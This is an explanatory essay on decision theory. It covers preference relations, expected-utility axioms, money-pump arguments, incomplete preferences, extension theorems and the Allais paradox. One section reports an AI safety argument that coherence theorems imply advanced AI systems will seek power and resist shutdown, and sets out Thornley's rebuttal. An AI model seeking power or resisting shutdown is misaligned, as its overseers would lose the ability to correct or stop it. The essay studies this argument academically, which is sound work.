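# Consistent and extendable models of a person's preferences, and why makeshift approximations fail in new situations

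## What is a preference model, and what is it for?

A preference model describes what a person would rather have, in a form that can be used to rank options. Economists estimate these models from records of what people bought or chose. Decision analysts, who help people make hard choices, build them in conversation with a client. Preference models are a subject in decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to choose.

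For example, Nadia is looking for a flat and cares about two things: the weekly rent and the length of her commute. A letting agent has shown her four flats.

| Flat | Weekly rent | Commute each way |
|---|---|---|
| A | £210 | 40 minutes |
| B | £240 | 30 minutes |
| C | £270 | 20 minutes |
| D | £220 | 50 minutes |

The agent has asked her about three pairs. She prefers A to B, B to C, and B to D. Nobody has asked her about the other three pairs.

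### From rankings to numbers

Nadia's answers make up a preference relation, which is a record of which options a person ranks at least as high as which others. If she ranks A at least as high as B but does not rank B at least as high as A, she strictly prefers A. If she ranks each at least as high as the other, she is indifferent between them, as she might be between identical flats on different floors of the same block.

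Preferences are complete when they rank every pair of options, allowing ties. Nadia's recorded preferences are incomplete because they leave some pairs unranked. Completeness is also less plausible when the options are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires a person to rank such options, and most decision theorists require only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without contradiction.

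A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they rank X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, they also rank X at least as high as Z. For example, if they like tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, they like tea at least as much as cocoa. If Nadia's preferences are transitive, her answers imply that she ranks A above C, although she never said so. They also imply that she ranks A above D, as expected, since A is both cheaper and nearer. They don't determine how she ranks C against D.

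A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the preferred option gets the higher number. A film fan's star ratings are a utility function if she always prefers the film with more stars and is indifferent when the stars are equal. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so ratings of 5, 4 and 1 represent the same ranking of three films as 500, 4 and −7.

A representation theorem connects rankings with numbers. It starts from conditions on a ranking and ends with the existence of a utility function that represents it. For a finite set of options the conditions are exactly completeness and transitivity. Such preferences sort the options into a single line, with ties sharing a place, and one can then number the places from the bottom. Infinite sets need more. Suppose rents and journey times could take any value at all, and Nadia always took the cheaper flat however long the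 journey, looking at time only to separate flats with equal rents. Her preferences would be complete and transitive, yet no utility function would represent them. Gérard Debreu gave this kind of example in 1954. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) cites it as a failure on finite sets too, which the numbering argument rules out.)

If Nadia's ranking meets the theorem's conditions, an observer can treat her as if she were picking the option with the highest number, whether or not she actually thinks in numbers.

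Most real choices involve chance, and for these, ranking the outcomes is not enough. A lottery is an option that gives each of several outcomes with a stated probability, such as a raffle ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning a bicycle. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the bicycle has utility 50 and winning nothing has utility 0, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.5. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the guaranteed amount of money a person finds exactly as good as the lottery. If someone would be equally happy with the ticket or £3, the ticket's certainty equivalent for that person is £3.

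Star ratings don't work for this averaging. A lottery with even chances of outcomes rated 2 and 4 averages 3, and one with even chances of outcomes rated 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first looks better. If the top outcome is re-rated from 5 to 10, the four outcomes stay in the same order, but the second lottery now averages 5 and looks better.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found the missing information in people's preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the method with an example about holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then offer her a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between the other two cities. We adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that chance is ¾, Bangkok gets ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 =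 ¾. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature. If we assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff instead, Bangkok would get 4.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which this procedure always works. Preferences over lotteries must be complete and transitive. They must be continuous, meaning that for any three options in order of preference, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. They must also satisfy the independence axiom, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change their ranking. If and only if all four conditions hold, there is a utility function whose expected value orders the lotteries as the person does. Leonard Savage proved a related result in 1954 for gambles without stated probabilities. In his theorem, both the person's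 probabilities and her utilities are derived from her preferences.

### Describing, predicting and advising

How good a preference model is depends on what it is for. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, Bell, Raiffa and Tversky judge three kinds of model by different tests. A descriptive model has to match the choices people make, a normative one has to be an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, and a prescriptive one has to help real people make better decisions. They point out that an objection to a model in one role need not count against it in another.

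Their descriptive heading covers both recorded choices and future ones, which are better kept apart. Economists are mostly interested in the future ones. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, quotes the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel on the usual routine. The economist picks a family of utility functions with adjustable parameters, estimates the parameters from observed choices, and then uses the fitted function to infer the best option in situations where nobody has observed a choice. The economist can check the fit to old choices at once, but the accuracy of the later inferences depends on behaviour that is not in the data.

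Advising someone or acting for her requires more than predicting her choices correctly. If the agent signs a lease in Nadia's name, the flat should be one she would stand by after thinking about it, which may not be the one she would have chosen in a panic.

An experiment by Barbara McNeil and her colleagues, which Bell and colleagues discuss, illustrates the difference between these standards. In it, 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined that they had lung cancer and chose between two treatments. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 10 die during it and 38 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have treatment B, none die during it and 26 are alive after five years. When the figures were given as numbers of survivors, 37% of subjects preferred B, compared with 61% when the same figures were given as numbers of deaths.

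The two percentages are enough to describe what happened. Predicting what the next patient will choose also requires knowing how the leaflet words the figures. An adviser can't assume that either percentage shows what patients really prefer, because the treatments were the same in both groups and only the wording differed. The subjects couldn't resolve this for her either, because most of those who saw their own inconsistency were inclined to change an answer but were unsure which.

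An adviser can also use consistency to help a person decide, whereas a description would only record where it is missing. Suppose the agent asks Nadia to choose between A and C, and she can't because she doesn't know how to weigh £60 a week against twenty minutes each way. The agent can remind her that she prefers A to B and B to C, and ask whether she therefore prefers A to C. Bell and colleagues describe this technique, in which the analyst invents the middle option, but warn that the client may come away believing in a preference she does not have. They suggest also trying to build a chain in the opposite direction.

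### Choices and judgements

"Nadia prefers A to B" can mean only that she would choose A if both were on offer. Paul Samuelson introduced this approach to economics in 1938, when he proposed to do without utility and work from choices alone, and his proposal grew into revealed preference theory. The sentence can also mean that Nadia judges A to be the better flat, and that her judgement helps explain why she signs for it. Dietrich and List (2016) defend this second reading in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. They hold that preferences are real but that nobody observes them directly, much like electrons.

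The two readings differ on whether preferences are complete. If preferences are dispositions to choose, they are automatically complete, since a person who has to take one of two flats will take one. If they are judgements, Nadia can choose C over D without having a view about which is better, so her preferences can be incomplete.

Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, objects that a bare disposition to choose can neither explain nor justify a choice. "She chose A because she is disposed to choose A" gives no reason for choosing A. A second objection is that choices also depend on beliefs. Beck borrows the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado. A model on which Sam likes wasabi fits the recorded choice perfectly but will probably mispredict what Sam eats next. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that such cases require only a limited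 concession. The modeller has to include some of the agent's mental states in the description of the options, but can still treat preference itself as a matter of behaviour.

That reply may be enough for an economist forecasting demand. It is less useful to an adviser, who needs to know what Nadia would defend as well as what she would do. Bradley allows for a middle position, on which one can hold that all knowledge of preferences ultimately rests on observed choices without equating preferences with choices. On this view, what Nadia chose is evidence about her judgement, and like other evidence it can be misleading.

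Even an accurate model of Nadia's judgements would not be a model of her comfort. People choose out of concern for relatives, a sense of justice or loyalty to a tradition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences concludes that one cannot tie preference closely to both choice and the chooser's own welfare. If Nadia takes a distant flat to be near her father, that would not mean she enjoys long train journeys. Her judgements may also not be fully formed before an analyst asks about them. Bell and colleagues think the analyst and the client have to construct utilities bit by bit, and they call it a myth that utilities already exist inside people for an analyst to uncover.

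### Three models of Nadia

The simplest model of Nadia's preferences is a list of her three answers. The list describes those answers perfectly, but it gives no way to predict whether she prefers C or D.

The agent uses a rule of thumb: she takes the cheaper flat unless it adds more than fifteen minutes to the journey. The rule reproduces all three answers and gives an answer for every other pair of flats. It is an ad hoc approximation, meaning a rule fitted to a limited set of choices, with no requirement that it be consistent or apply beyond them.

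A utility function could take the form

u = −(weekly rent in pounds) − 2 × (minutes each way),

so that an extra minute each way is as bad as £2 more in rent. The flats then score −290 for A, −300 for B, −310 for C and −320 for D.

| Pair | Nadia's answer | Rule of thumb | Utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A | A |
| B or C | B | B | B |
| B or D | B | B | B |
| A or C | not asked | C | A |
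| A or D | not asked | A | A |
| C or D | not asked | C | C |

The rule and the function give the same results on the recorded answers. They differ on A against C, where the cheaper flat adds twenty minutes, so the rule favours C. The rule then ranks A over B, B over C and C over A, and no assignment of numbers to the flats can represent that circle. The problem arises among flats Nadia had already seen, in a comparison the agent had not yet asked her about.

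The utility function cannot produce circular preferences, but it can still be wrong. The £2 a minute was a guess, and any figure between £1 and £3 fits Nadia's three answers equally well. Suppose a flat comes up at £90 a week, two hours from work. At £2 a minute it scores −330 and ranks below A. At £1.40 a minute it scores −258, against −266 for A, and ranks above it. Both versions are complete and transitive, and both fit everything Nadia has told the agent. A model therefore needs more than fit before anyone should trust it on a flat unlike any she has seen.

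## Why should a person's preferences be consistent?

The letting agent's rule of thumb, unlike the utility function, ranked Nadia's flats in a circle. That counts against the rule only if something is wrong with circular preferences. Decision theorists usually list a few conditions on preferences, then try to show that a rational person would meet them.

### The axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are tickets in other lotteries. If X and Z are lotteries, pX + (1 − p)Z is the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Completeness and transitivity apply to these lotteries just as they do to flats. The other two axioms, stated exactly, are:

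1. Continuity: if a person strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that she strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to Y, and Y to qX + (1 − q)Z.
2. Independence: if she strictly prefers X to Y, then for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1, she strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z.

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that a person would accept no chance of them, however small, for a modest gain. Some people say they would take no risk of death for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they would presumably cross the street to pick up a $10 bill. Independence requires a person to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common when choosing between them. Many people break this rule in a pair of choices devised by Maurice Allais and see nothing wrong with their answers.

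Together the four axioms guarantee a utility function u for which she ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when

Σ p_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability that X gives outcome o, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Since only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, another function u′ represents the same preferences exactly when u′ = au + b, for some positive number a and some number b.

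Ratios between differences in utility therefore carry information about the person. In the holiday example, the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff, whatever zero and unit we choose. A single utility value means nothing on its own, and comparing utilities between people is also meaningless. Two travellers with identical preferences fit the same utility function, even if one thinks Amsterdam would be torture and Cardiff a dream, and the other thinks the options range from quite bad to bad.

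The theorem shows what follows if a person satisfies the axioms, but not why anyone should satisfy them. The best-known argument that people should is the money-pump argument, which is meant to show that people with inconsistent preferences can lose money and get nothing in return.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose Nadia really did prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. She has a reservation on A. The agent offers to move it to C for £20, and she accepts because she prefers C. For the same reason, she pays £20 to move it from C to B, and another £20 to move it from B back to A. She has now paid £60 for the reservation she started with, and the agent can offer her the same trades again.

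Donald Davidson and two colleagues published an early argument of this sort in 1955. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends it at book length. Simplified a little, his premises are:

1. If Nadia prefers one flat to another, she would give up some small amount to have it instead.
2. She knows all the offers in advance, and at each one she follows her preferences among the results she can still reach.
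3. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for nothing.
4. If some preferences would force a person to act irrationally in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational, however unlikely the situation.

If Nadia refuses to pay for anything, even a penny to trade A for C, she barely preferred C to A. The payment could be money or anything else she cares about slightly.

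Foresight is a better defence. If Nadia knows the three offers are coming, she can work backwards from the last. If she held B, she would pay to return to A. Moving from C to B would therefore leave her back at A, having paid £60 in total, so she stays at C. She has then paid £20 for a flat she likes better than her original one, and nobody has exploited her.

Gustafsson replies with a different sequence of offers. The agent first asks for £20 to leave the reservation on A and end the conversation. If Nadia refuses, the agent will offer to move it to B for free, and if she refuses that too, to C for free. She works backwards again, starting from the bottom row of the table.

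| Offer | Result if she accepts | Result she expects if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay £20 and keep A | A, less £20 | B | Accept |
| Move to B | B | C | Accept |
| Move to C | C | A | Accept |

Nadia pays the £20, although she could have kept A for nothing by saying no three times. This sequence also avoids a weakness of earlier pumps against people with foresight. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* explains that working backwards normally requires a person to trust her own rationality even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Here, accepting any offer ends the bargaining, so Nadia only has to trust that she will choose rationally if she has done so up to that point.

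Gustafsson accepts that paying is sensible, given that Nadia can't control what she will do later. He criticizes the preferences that put her in that position.

She might instead make a plan and stick to it, but every way of saving the £20 means acting against one of the three preferences in the circle. She can keep A for nothing only by turning down C at the last offer, although she prefers C to A. She can end up with C only by passing over B, which she prefers to C, and with B only by passing over A at £20, which she prefers to B. Defenders of resolute choice, such as Edward McClennen, think a person can rationally act against a preference for the sake of an earlier plan. Gustafsson holds that only the options still open to her should count. Either way, she is no longer choosing by her circular preferences, so resolve is a weak defence of having them.

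Gustafsson also considers a more cautious rule, under which Nadia avoids any first step that could lead to a result she would reject if all the results were offered at once. This rule blocks the sequence above, so he gives a longer one with chance events between the offers. Every first step in the longer sequence could lead to such a result, so the rule can't keep her from paying.

The remaining premise is that a merely possible loss shows that the preferences are irrational. Gustafsson accepts that Nadia may never meet such an agent, and he doesn't claim that circular preferences usually do harm. *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), however, denies that arguments of this kind show that the conditions they support are inherently rational. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whom the paper criticises, thinks they have no force when the choices are spread over time.

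An adviser has a simpler reason to avoid a model with circular preferences. If all three flats are available and Nadia's preferences are circular, she will prefer another flat to whichever one the adviser picks. The model therefore can't help the adviser choose, even if nobody ever tries to exploit Nadia.

Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the standard argument also fails to fully establish transitivity, because it applies only to circles of strict preferences. Someone might be indifferent between A and B and between B and C, yet prefer A to C. Her preferences violate transitivity, but nobody can count on her to swap options she likes equally. Mongin discusses Gustafsson's 2010 attempt to close this gap. It replaces the three options with lotteries and adds a dominance principle, roughly that one lottery is better than another if its result is better whatever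 happens.

### When a person can't rank two options

Money pumps are even less effective against incomplete preferences. Bales, Cohen and Handfield give an example in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Someone is choosing between a picnic and bowling, and prefers neither. She then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. She would rather pay the old fare, but the increase doesn't make her prefer bowling. If she had been indifferent between the two, the increase would have made her prefer bowling, because even a tiny loss breaks an exact tie. She instead has what philosophers call a preferential gap.

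No utility function can represent her preferences. If having no preference between two options meant that they had equal utility, the picnic at the old fare would have the same utility as bowling, and so would the picnic at the new fare. The two picnics would then have equal utility, but she prefers the cheaper one. John Wentworth and David Lorell make the same point about pizza toppings in *Why Not Subagents?*.

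Gaps in her preferences may let someone exploit her. Suppose she has a ticket for the picnic at the old fare. She doesn't prefer the picnic to bowling, so she may swap it for bowling. She doesn't prefer bowling to the picnic at the higher new fare either, so she may swap again. She now has the same picnic at a higher price, and would pay a few cents to get the old fare back. Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, uses this kind of sequence against Caspar Hare's theory, prospectism, which allows a person to choose any option that comes out best on some consistent way of filling the gaps in her preferences. Peterson argues that we should reject any theory that permits a series of choices the person knows in advance will end in a sure loss.

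The pump is weak because this person could accept or decline either swap without acting against any preference, whereas Nadia preferred to accept each offer in her circle. Gustafsson adds that the pump would be a poor way to make money, since this person might stop after the first swap, and the other party would then have given up bowling for a picnic.

In a reply that Peterson mentions, Nicolas Espinoza suggests that a rational person swaps only for an option that is equal or better. This rule stops the pump but can make her miss a gain. Suppose she starts with the picnic at the new fare, and can get it at the old, lower fare only by first swapping to bowling. Under Espinoza's rule, she would refuse the first swap and keep the more expensive picnic.

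Bales and colleagues point to another possibility, due to Michael Mandler, that people take their past choices into account. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) gives a rule of this kind, under which a person never chooses an option she considers strictly worse than one she has turned down. If she has given up the picnic at the old fare, she can go bowling but can't then swap to the picnic at the new fare.

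Thornley argues that this rule never makes her act against a strict preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from them. Suppose she gave up X for a choice between Y and Z, and the rule now forbids Y because it is worse than X. Taking Z would go against a strict preference only if she thought Z worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, so she would have foreseen that giving up X could only leave her worse off, and would have kept it.

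Nadia, with her circular preferences, could save her £20 only by overriding one of them, but someone with a gap in her preferences can protect herself by how she chooses between options when she has no preference. The rule conflicts with Gustafsson's principle that only options still open should matter, so the dispute over completeness depends largely on whether that principle is right. Gustafsson thinks money pumps support completeness, transitivity and independence, and come close to supporting continuity, but Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the last three all assume completeness.

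*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends the defence to choices involving chance. Under its rule, a person chooses, from the plans that are acceptable now, one that was not strictly worse than any of the others at an earlier point. The essay proves that a person who follows this rule while planning ahead will never knowingly accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. Her preferences don't have to be transitive; they only have to avoid circles of "at least as good as" that contain a strict preference, a condition called Suzumura consistency. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) argues that rationality requires no more than this.

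A person following such a rule can seem to have no gaps in her preferences. Once she has given up the cheaper picnic for bowling, she will refuse the more expensive picnic, just as she would if she preferred bowling. The essay compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone for the water. Anyone who records a preference for hay may predict its next choice wrongly. It is easy to make the same mistake with data on people who had to choose.

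### The argument over coherence theorems

Thornley was writing about a claim common in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems. The claim is that "coherence theorems" show that any agent will be liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introductory essay, refers to a very large family of these theorems. Many writers infer that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, and will therefore probably seek power and resist being shut down.

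Thornley argues that no theorem shows that people who fail to maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms with utility functions, and neither is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only a person's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem, a result in statistics, links undominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments do concern dominated strategies, but they rely on premises that one can reasonably reject.

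Some critics thought Thornley was arguing about a word. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* said one could just as well deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting, on the grounds that the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Thornley replied that he had taken his definition from the people making the claim. The comparison with Arrow seems fair as a complaint about the title, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a theorem about a kind of coherence. But it doesn't supply the link between incomplete preferences and avoidable loss that the inference needs. A follow-up, *Let’s look for coherence theorems*, gives a more precise version of the claim, that maximising expected utility is the only undominated way to play a game, and argues that it is false in general.

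Wentworth and Lorell's challenge is stronger. They argue that agents with gaps in their preferences follow dominated strategies and therefore tend to make commitments that fill the gaps. Their argument applies to an agent that refuses any swap it doesn't strictly prefer, since that agent can miss gains just as the person following Espinoza's rule can. An agent that plans across the whole sequence of offers doesn't have this problem. The case for commitments is stronger when an agent can't look ahead and someone else sets its preferences beforehand, but that is a case about good design for a particular environment, not about what rationality requires.

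### How finely should we describe the options?

Another objection to consistency is that people may compare different pairs of options on different features. Suppose someone compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty, because those features stand out in each pair. Her preferences could then be circular, and some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, see no reason why they shouldn't be. John Broome disagrees, arguing that transitivity holds whether or not the comparison changes what a car is like for her. If it does, he argues, the description of the option should include the change; otherwise, the comparison shouldn't affect how desirable she finds the car.

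But the requirement to be consistent may then be too easy to meet. Suppose Nadia describes her options as "A when B was available", "A when C was available", and so on. She prefers "A when B was available" to B, and C to "A when C was available". These are two different options, so her preferences no longer form a circle. Anyone could remove any circle this way, so the requirement would exclude nothing. Nadia can also block the money pump by saying that "A, after paying for something I could have kept" is a different option from A at £20 less, and that she likes it less than B.

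Broome answers that two options count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference between them. In his best-known example, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between home and mountaineering, he would rather go mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. It is reasonable to care about being a coward, so staying at home as a coward is a different option from staying at home when the alternative was Rome, and Maurice's preferences contain no circle. Nadia could make the same defence if flat C were next door to her mother, who would be hurt if she turned it down. If her only reason is that C was available, her preferences still contain a circle.

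Gustafsson adopts a version of this principle, on which outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He tests it on three cups of coffee, with one, two and three lumps of sugar. You can taste the difference between one lump and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. If you should be indifferent whenever you can't taste a difference, the first two cups count as the same and so do the last two, which makes all three the same. He replies that you can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one tastes noticeably different from three and two does not.

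A drawback of Broome's principle is that consistency no longer depends only on how preferences fit together, since somebody also has to judge which concerns are reasonable. An adviser can discuss that with Nadia, but a forecaster has less reason to care, because a silly concern may still predict what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative that suits forecasting better, in which the modeller weighs how well a description fits the person's attitudes against its simplicity. It also describes a more relaxed response, associated with Francesco Guala, which uses expected utility to organise what we know about people's beliefs and desires, rather than as a test they can fail.

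To predict Nadia's choices, we have to limit how finely we split the options, even if nobody is judging her rationality. If she prefers A to B and B to C, we can infer that she prefers A to C only if B is the same option in both comparisons. If we treat "B when A was available" and "B when C was available" as different options, her two answers have no option in common, and we can't use transitivity to predict her choice between A and C.

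Her four flats form six pairs, so splitting them in this way turns four options into twelve, each appearing in only one pair. Her three answers involve six of the twelve, and the three unasked pairs involve the other six, so any prediction about those pairs would be consistent with everything she has said. More questions wouldn't help with some comparisons, because nobody can offer her a choice between C and "A when only B was available". Offering C would make the description of A false.

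A distinction that applies to many choices is much more useful. If Nadia turns down C and minds having hurt her mother, the agent can add that concern to the model and expect it to matter again when another flat comes up on the same street.

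## When can partial preferences be extended without contradiction?

Nadia has never compared flat C with flat D. If the agent needs a full ranking of the four flats, someone has to fill that gap without overturning anything she has already said. The result would be an extension of her preferences. Andrikopoulos (2017), in *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories*, gives the exact definition. A relation Q is an extension of a relation R if it meets two conditions:

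1. Whenever X ranks at least as high as Y in R, it does so in Q.
2. Whenever X ranks strictly above Y in R, it does so in Q.

Without the second condition, extending preferences would be trivial, because a ranking could make all four flats tie. Tied options each rank at least as high as the other, so this ranking would meet the first condition whatever Nadia had said, even for the circle that the rule of thumb produced. But it would turn all her strict preferences into ties.

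### Filling the gaps one at a time

Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order can be extended to a linear order. A partial order is a transitive relation that has no ties between different options but may leave some pairs unranked. A linear order is a partial order that ranks every pair. For a finite set of options, the proof gives a procedure for ranking the unranked pairs.

Suppose the agent finds two more flats, E and F. Nadia prefers E to F but can't compare either with the first four. Among those four, she prefers A to B, and B to both C and D. We can take any unranked pair, say F and A, and put F above A. Since E is above F, transitivity then requires E to be above A, and both E and F to be above B, C and D. This one decision adds eight rankings and leaves only C and D unranked relative to each other. Putting A above F would have added only that ranking, because nothing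 is ranked above A or below F.

In general, to put X above Y when the two are unranked, we put X and everything above it over Y and everything below it. This can't create a circle. Any circle would include a new ranking, which leads down to Y or something below it. To continue the circle, the old rankings would have to lead down from there to X or something above it. By transitivity, Y would then already have been above X, but the two were unranked.

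Each step ranks at least one pair of options that was previously unranked, so with finitely many options the procedure ends in a linear order. With infinitely many it may never end, and the general proof relies on a principle of set theory called Zorn's lemma. As Andrikopoulos notes, the theorem is then not constructive, meaning that it guarantees an extension exists but doesn't provide a way to find one.

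The agent can fill any single gap in either direction, but filling several gaps separately can create a circle. This could happen if Nadia has not ranked three flats at all. Kenneth Arrow proved a version of the theorem that is more useful here. If no two options in a set are ranked against each other, even after applying transitivity, then any consistent ranking of that set agrees with some extension of the original preferences. C, D and E form such a set, so Nadia could rank those three in any consistent order and the agent could still complete the list. Arrow's version also covers preferences with ties.

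### Circles in an incomplete record

Nadia's three original answers, as recorded, aren't transitive, because they don't include A over C. They can still be extended, so transitivity isn't necessary. In 1976, Kotaro Suzumura proved that a relation has a complete and transitive extension if and only if it meets a condition called Suzumura consistency. A relation meets this condition if, whenever a chain of "at least as high as" rankings leads from X to Y, it does not rank Y strictly above X.

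To prove one half, suppose a chain leads from X to Y, but Y ranks strictly above X. A transitive extension has to keep both, but the chain would then put X at least as high as Y, which contradicts the strict ranking. For the other half, take a consistent relation and add everything that follows by transitivity. Because the relation is consistent, no strict preference becomes a tie. The result is a transitive relation with gaps, and by Arrow's version of Szpilrajn's theorem, it can be completed.

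Nadia's three answers pass the test, since no chain leads back to A. A person who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, and has never compared A with C, also passes. A relation that Andrikopoulos gives for another purpose fails. In terms of flats, a client with five to choose from:

- prefers the first to the second;
- prefers the second to the third and the fifth;
- is indifferent between the third and the fourth;
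- prefers the fourth to the first.

Her preferences among the first four flats form a cycle that contains strict preferences, so no complete and transitive ranking can agree with all her answers. Yet her answers about any three of the flats are consistent. If she had compared every pair, any inconsistency would show up among some three options, because transitivity is a condition on three options at a time. When some comparisons are missing, the analyst has to follow chains of comparisons of any length to find inconsistencies.

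Richard Bradley holds that rationality requires only Suzumura consistency. By the theorem, this is equivalent to requiring only that a person's preferences have a complete and transitive extension.

### The Allais choices

Expected utility theory requires more than a complete and transitive ranking, and some records that pass Suzumura's test have no extension that meets its other axioms. Maurice Allais's choices are the standard example. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes:

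| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| L | nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| M | £1 million | £1 million | nothing |
| N | nothing | £5 million | nothing |

Many people choose K, which guarantees £1 million, over L. Many of them also choose N over M, because a 10% chance of £5 million looks better to them than an 11% chance of £1 million.

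These two choices have no lottery in common, so they can't form a circle. By Suzumura's theorem, some complete and transitive ranking therefore extends them. For example, someone could rank every lottery that always pays something above every lottery that might pay nothing, and rank the lotteries within each group by their average winnings. She would rank K first, then L, N and M, which agrees with both choices.

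Now suppose that a utility function u represents her preferences by expected utility. Choosing K over L means that

u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m) + 0.89 u(1m) + 0.01 u(0),

and choosing N over M means that

0.10 u(5m) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1m) + 0.89 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(1m) from both sides of the first inequality and 0.89 u(0) from both sides of the second gives

0.11 u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0),

0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1m).

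These contradict each other whatever numbers we assign to the three prizes, so no expected-utility ranking extends the two choices, no matter how cautious the person is or how little she cares about money beyond the first million.

Describing the outcomes differently can avoid the contradiction. Drawing ticket 1 in lottery L means getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed £1 million, which may be worse than getting nothing in N. If getting nothing in N has utility 0, £1 million has 1 and £5 million has 1.2, both choices maximise expected utility as long as getting nothing in L has a utility below −1. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, thinks this kind of reply gives some support to expected utility as a standard of rationality. He finds the reply unattractive in a descriptive theory, because once outcomes include feelings such as regret, an observer can hardly tell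 what choice a person faces.

Another way is to weaken the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Lara Buchak in which how much a bad outcome contributes to a lottery's value depends partly on the lottery's other possible outcomes. Her theory allows both choices without redescribing anything. Whether a set of preferences has a consistent extension therefore depends on which axioms the extension must satisfy.

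### Gaps as sets of utility functions

If preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility except completeness, we can always complete them without violating the others, so incompleteness alone never causes the Allais problem. Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, credit this result to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok also show how to represent such preferences without completing them, a problem that Aumann (1962) raised in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*.

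The representation uses a set of utility functions instead of one. The person ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when

Σ p_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) u(o) for every u in the set.

If some functions in the set favour X and others favour Y, she doesn't rank the two. Dubra and colleagues prove that such a set exists when the possible prizes form a compact metric space, which is true of any finite list of prizes.

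Another traveller shares the ranking in the holiday example, with Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, but she can't name an exact chance of Cardiff that makes the lottery as good as Bangkok. She prefers the lottery if the chance of Cardiff is at least 80%, prefers Bangkok if it is at most 60%, and has no preference in between. We can represent her preferences with a set of utility functions that all assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, with one function for each value of Bangkok from 0.6 to 0.8.

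A lottery with a 70% chance of Cardiff is better than Bangkok on some of these functions and worse on others. Raising the chance to 71% improves the lottery on every function, but still doesn't make it better than Bangkok on all of them. The choice between the picnic and bowling follows the same pattern.

Picking one function from the set gives a complete ranking, but not every such ranking is an extension of her preferences. If Bangkok has utility 0.8, it ties with a lottery that has an 80% chance of Cardiff. She strictly prefers that lottery to Bangkok, so this ranking violates the second condition in the definition. Any value strictly between 0.6 and 0.8 preserves all her strict preferences.

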